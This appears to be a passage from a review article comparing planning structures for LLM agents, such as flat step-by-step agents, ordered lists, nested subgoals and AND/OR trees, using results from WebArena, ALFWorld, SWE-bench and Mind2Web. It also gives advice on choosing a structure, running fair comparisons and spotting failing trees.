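| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen 3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 21.1 |

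The "enforced list" agent works through one step at a time and can revise the remaining steps after each. The "nested subgoals" agent splits the task into parts, delegates them and combines the results, so its plan consists of AND nodes. It always beat the flat agent on WebArena, by 6 to 8 points, and on ALFWorld, by much more. On Mind2Web, where every method solved fewer than 15% of the tasks, it did worse than the flat agent with two of the three models.

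The "several plans" agent writes up to four complete plans, carries out each from a fresh start, and has a model pick the best run. The set of plans resembles an OR node at the root, except that the agent tries every alternative instead of stopping at the first success. The agent needs an environment that can be reset, so it isn't suitable for tasks such as making a real purchase.

To see how much the extra attempts helped, Oota and colleagues ran the flat agent three times and used the same method to pick a run. With DeepSeek-V4, the flat agent scored 45.2% on WebArena, well below the 58.0% for several plans. On SWE-bench, it scored 41.0%, slightly above the 40.0% for several plans.

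A single run with nested subgoals also beat the best-looking of three flat runs on ALFWorld, SWE-bench and WebArena, with both DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen 3.6. The smallest lead was 0.9 points, but the results are fairly good evidence that the benefit of nested subgoals doesn't come just from extra computation. No version combined nested subgoals with alternatives, so the experiment didn't test a full AND/OR tree.

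On ALFWorld, a model's rating of each plan's quality barely predicted whether the agent succeeded. The correlation was at most 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. When models chose a structure for each task, their choices did no better than assigning the same mix of structures at random. Testing a few structures on a sample of tasks therefore seems better than letting the model choose each time.

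### Planning everything in advance

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) compares a step-by-step agent with one that writes a full plan before its first action. Both used GPT-4o mini on all 812 WebArena tasks. To measure how the agents worked, Shahnovsky and Dror carried out 794 of the tasks themselves and recorded each step.

| | Step by step | Full plan in advance |
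|---|---|---|
| Human steps that the agent also took | 82% | 58% |
| Average number of steps (7.9 for people) | 15.0 | 20.2 |
| Departures from the human path that the agent recovered from | 36% | 31% |
| Intended actions that the agent actually performed | 82% | 89% |

In one task, the agent had to find how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. Its plan never selected "Foot" as the mode of travel. A person looking at the page can see that another mode is selected, but the agent wrote its plan before it reached that page.

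The paper reports overall success rates of 38.4% for the step-by-step agent and 36.3% for the advance planner. These can't be averages of the results by site, because neither agent scored above 13% on any site. They are close to the sums of the five site scores, which suggests a calculation error. According to the text, advance planning also helped on the shopping site, but the table shows the success rate there falling from 5.0% to 2.5%. The measurements of individual steps are therefore more useful than the success rates.

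Shahnovsky and Dror recommend advance planning for fixed procedures, such as publishing a scheduled post, and step-by-step planning when the next page is hard to predict. This advice is sensible, but they don't test it directly. A tree that grows during the task, like StructuredAgent's, is a compromise between the two approaches.

### An easier subgoal in view

Suppose an agent has to put a heated mug on a table. It is standing at the table with a cold mug. It could put the mug down in one action, but it should go to the microwave first.

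In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 116 ALFWorld situations like this, in which the object still had to be heated, cooled or cleaned before being put down. They tested six models set up to choose from a list of actions and give each a probability. One, JEV, assigned 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down, the easier subgoal, and only 14.6% to actions toward the subgoal that had to come first.

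They then removed the easier subgoal, leaving only the goal of heating the mug, and changed nothing else. JEV's probability for the required subgoal rose to 77.6%, and the other five models shifted in the same direction. The models could usually identify the necessary step, but did so less reliably when an easier one was present.

A general reminder to consider dependencies changed the models' success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. Adding a worked example about a heated mug raised Qwen's score from 46.6% to 58.6% with ordinary prompting, but lowered the strongest model's score from 89.7% to 85.3%.

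An ordered AND node or an ordered list could prevent this mistake by showing the agent only "heat the mug" until the mug is hot. Liu and colleagues didn't test either, but removing the easier subgoal from the prompt has much the same effect. They turned off reasoning in the general language models, and a model that thinks before acting may be less easily distracted.

Hiding later subgoals can also cause problems, such as a flight booking that conflicts with the rest of the trip. The program should therefore show any later requirements that affect the current choice and make clear which subgoal the agent is working on.

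### Choosing a structure

The first step is to run a flat agent on a sample of real tasks and read the failures. If it already solves nearly all of them, there is little for a tree to improve. Otherwise, the failures suggest what to try next:

| What the failures or tasks look like | What to try |
|---|---|
| The agent knows what to do but clicks the wrong thing or repeats itself | Better page descriptions, tools or training |
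| It skips steps or does them in the wrong order | An ordered list, showing one subgoal at a time |
| Later steps depend on pages it hasn't seen | A list that it extends as it goes |
| Some parts are long tasks in themselves | Nested AND nodes |
| There are several approaches that fail for different reasons | OR nodes |
| The parts share money, time or other limits | A record of what is left, and a check on the whole plan |

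For example, a flat agent can probably buy a ticket to Lyon on a familiar website. If the traveller also needs a hotel room and a restaurant reservation, a list helps the agent track all three. During a rail strike, the agent may have to compare trains, buses and hired cars, each with its own requirements, so an AND/OR tree becomes more useful.

A tree is safer to use when the agent can check whether each subgoal has succeeded, preferably with something more reliable than its own judgment. The agent should also be able to abandon an alternative without lasting harm, or else compare the options before acting on any of them.

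### A fair comparison

A fair test uses the same model, tasks, tools and background information for every version. If the tree's prompt includes advice about the website, the flat agent should get that advice too. Each pair in the table then measures the effect of one change:

| Compare | To measure |
|---|---|
| One flat run and several, with one answer selected | The effect of extra attempts |
| Several flat runs and an ordered list, at equal cost | The effect of splitting the task |
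| An ordered list and the full tree, at equal cost | The effect of the rest of the tree |
| The full tree with and without alternatives | The effect of OR nodes |
| The full tree with and without repair | The effect of changing failed nodes |

The budget should limit both actions and total cost. A limit on actions alone favours the version with a tree, which can make many model calls between actions. If the environment can be reset, versions that finish early or fail should be allowed to use the remaining budget for another attempt.

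When an agent makes several attempts, only the answer it selects should count, because counting any success credits it with answers it couldn't recognise as correct. DeepSeek-V4 solved 59.4% of the WebArena tasks in at least one of three flat runs, but 45.2% when only the selected run counted.

Small tests can easily mislead. Suppose that on 100 tasks, the tree solves 12 that the flat agent fails, and the flat agent solves 6 that the tree fails, putting the tree six percentage points ahead. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven among those 18 tasks would still occur about 24% of the time. With four times as many tasks and the same proportions, the chance would be under 1%. Running each version several times and reporting short and long tasks separately also helps.

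### Signs that a tree is failing

*Circular subgoals* appear when the agent keeps rewriting a goal without making it easier. A program can compare each new subgoal with those above it in the tree, but it may miss one that repeats an earlier subgoal in different words. A useful warning sign is a branch that has grown two or three levels without the agent acting or learning anything new. The program can then stop splitting the goal and have the agent attempt it or try another branch.

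Generating alternatives that the agent doesn't use wastes model calls. If the agent rarely reaches the second child of an OR node, it could wait until the first fails before generating another. If it does reach the second child but nearly always fails there too, the alternatives may share a fault.

*Completed children with an unmet parent* can have three causes, which the agent can distinguish by checking each child again:

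- If a child was never achieved, the original check was wrong.
- If a child was achieved but is no longer true, a later action undid it, so the order or the choice of actions needs to change.
- If every child is still true, the decomposition left something out, and the agent needs to add a subgoal.

An agent can also succeed without completing its plan. With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, plans with nested subgoals averaged 13 steps. The agent completed every step in only 37% of runs but succeeded at 84% of the tasks, so many of the steps must have been unnecessary. Checking the parent goal after each child would let an agent stop as soon as the goal is met.
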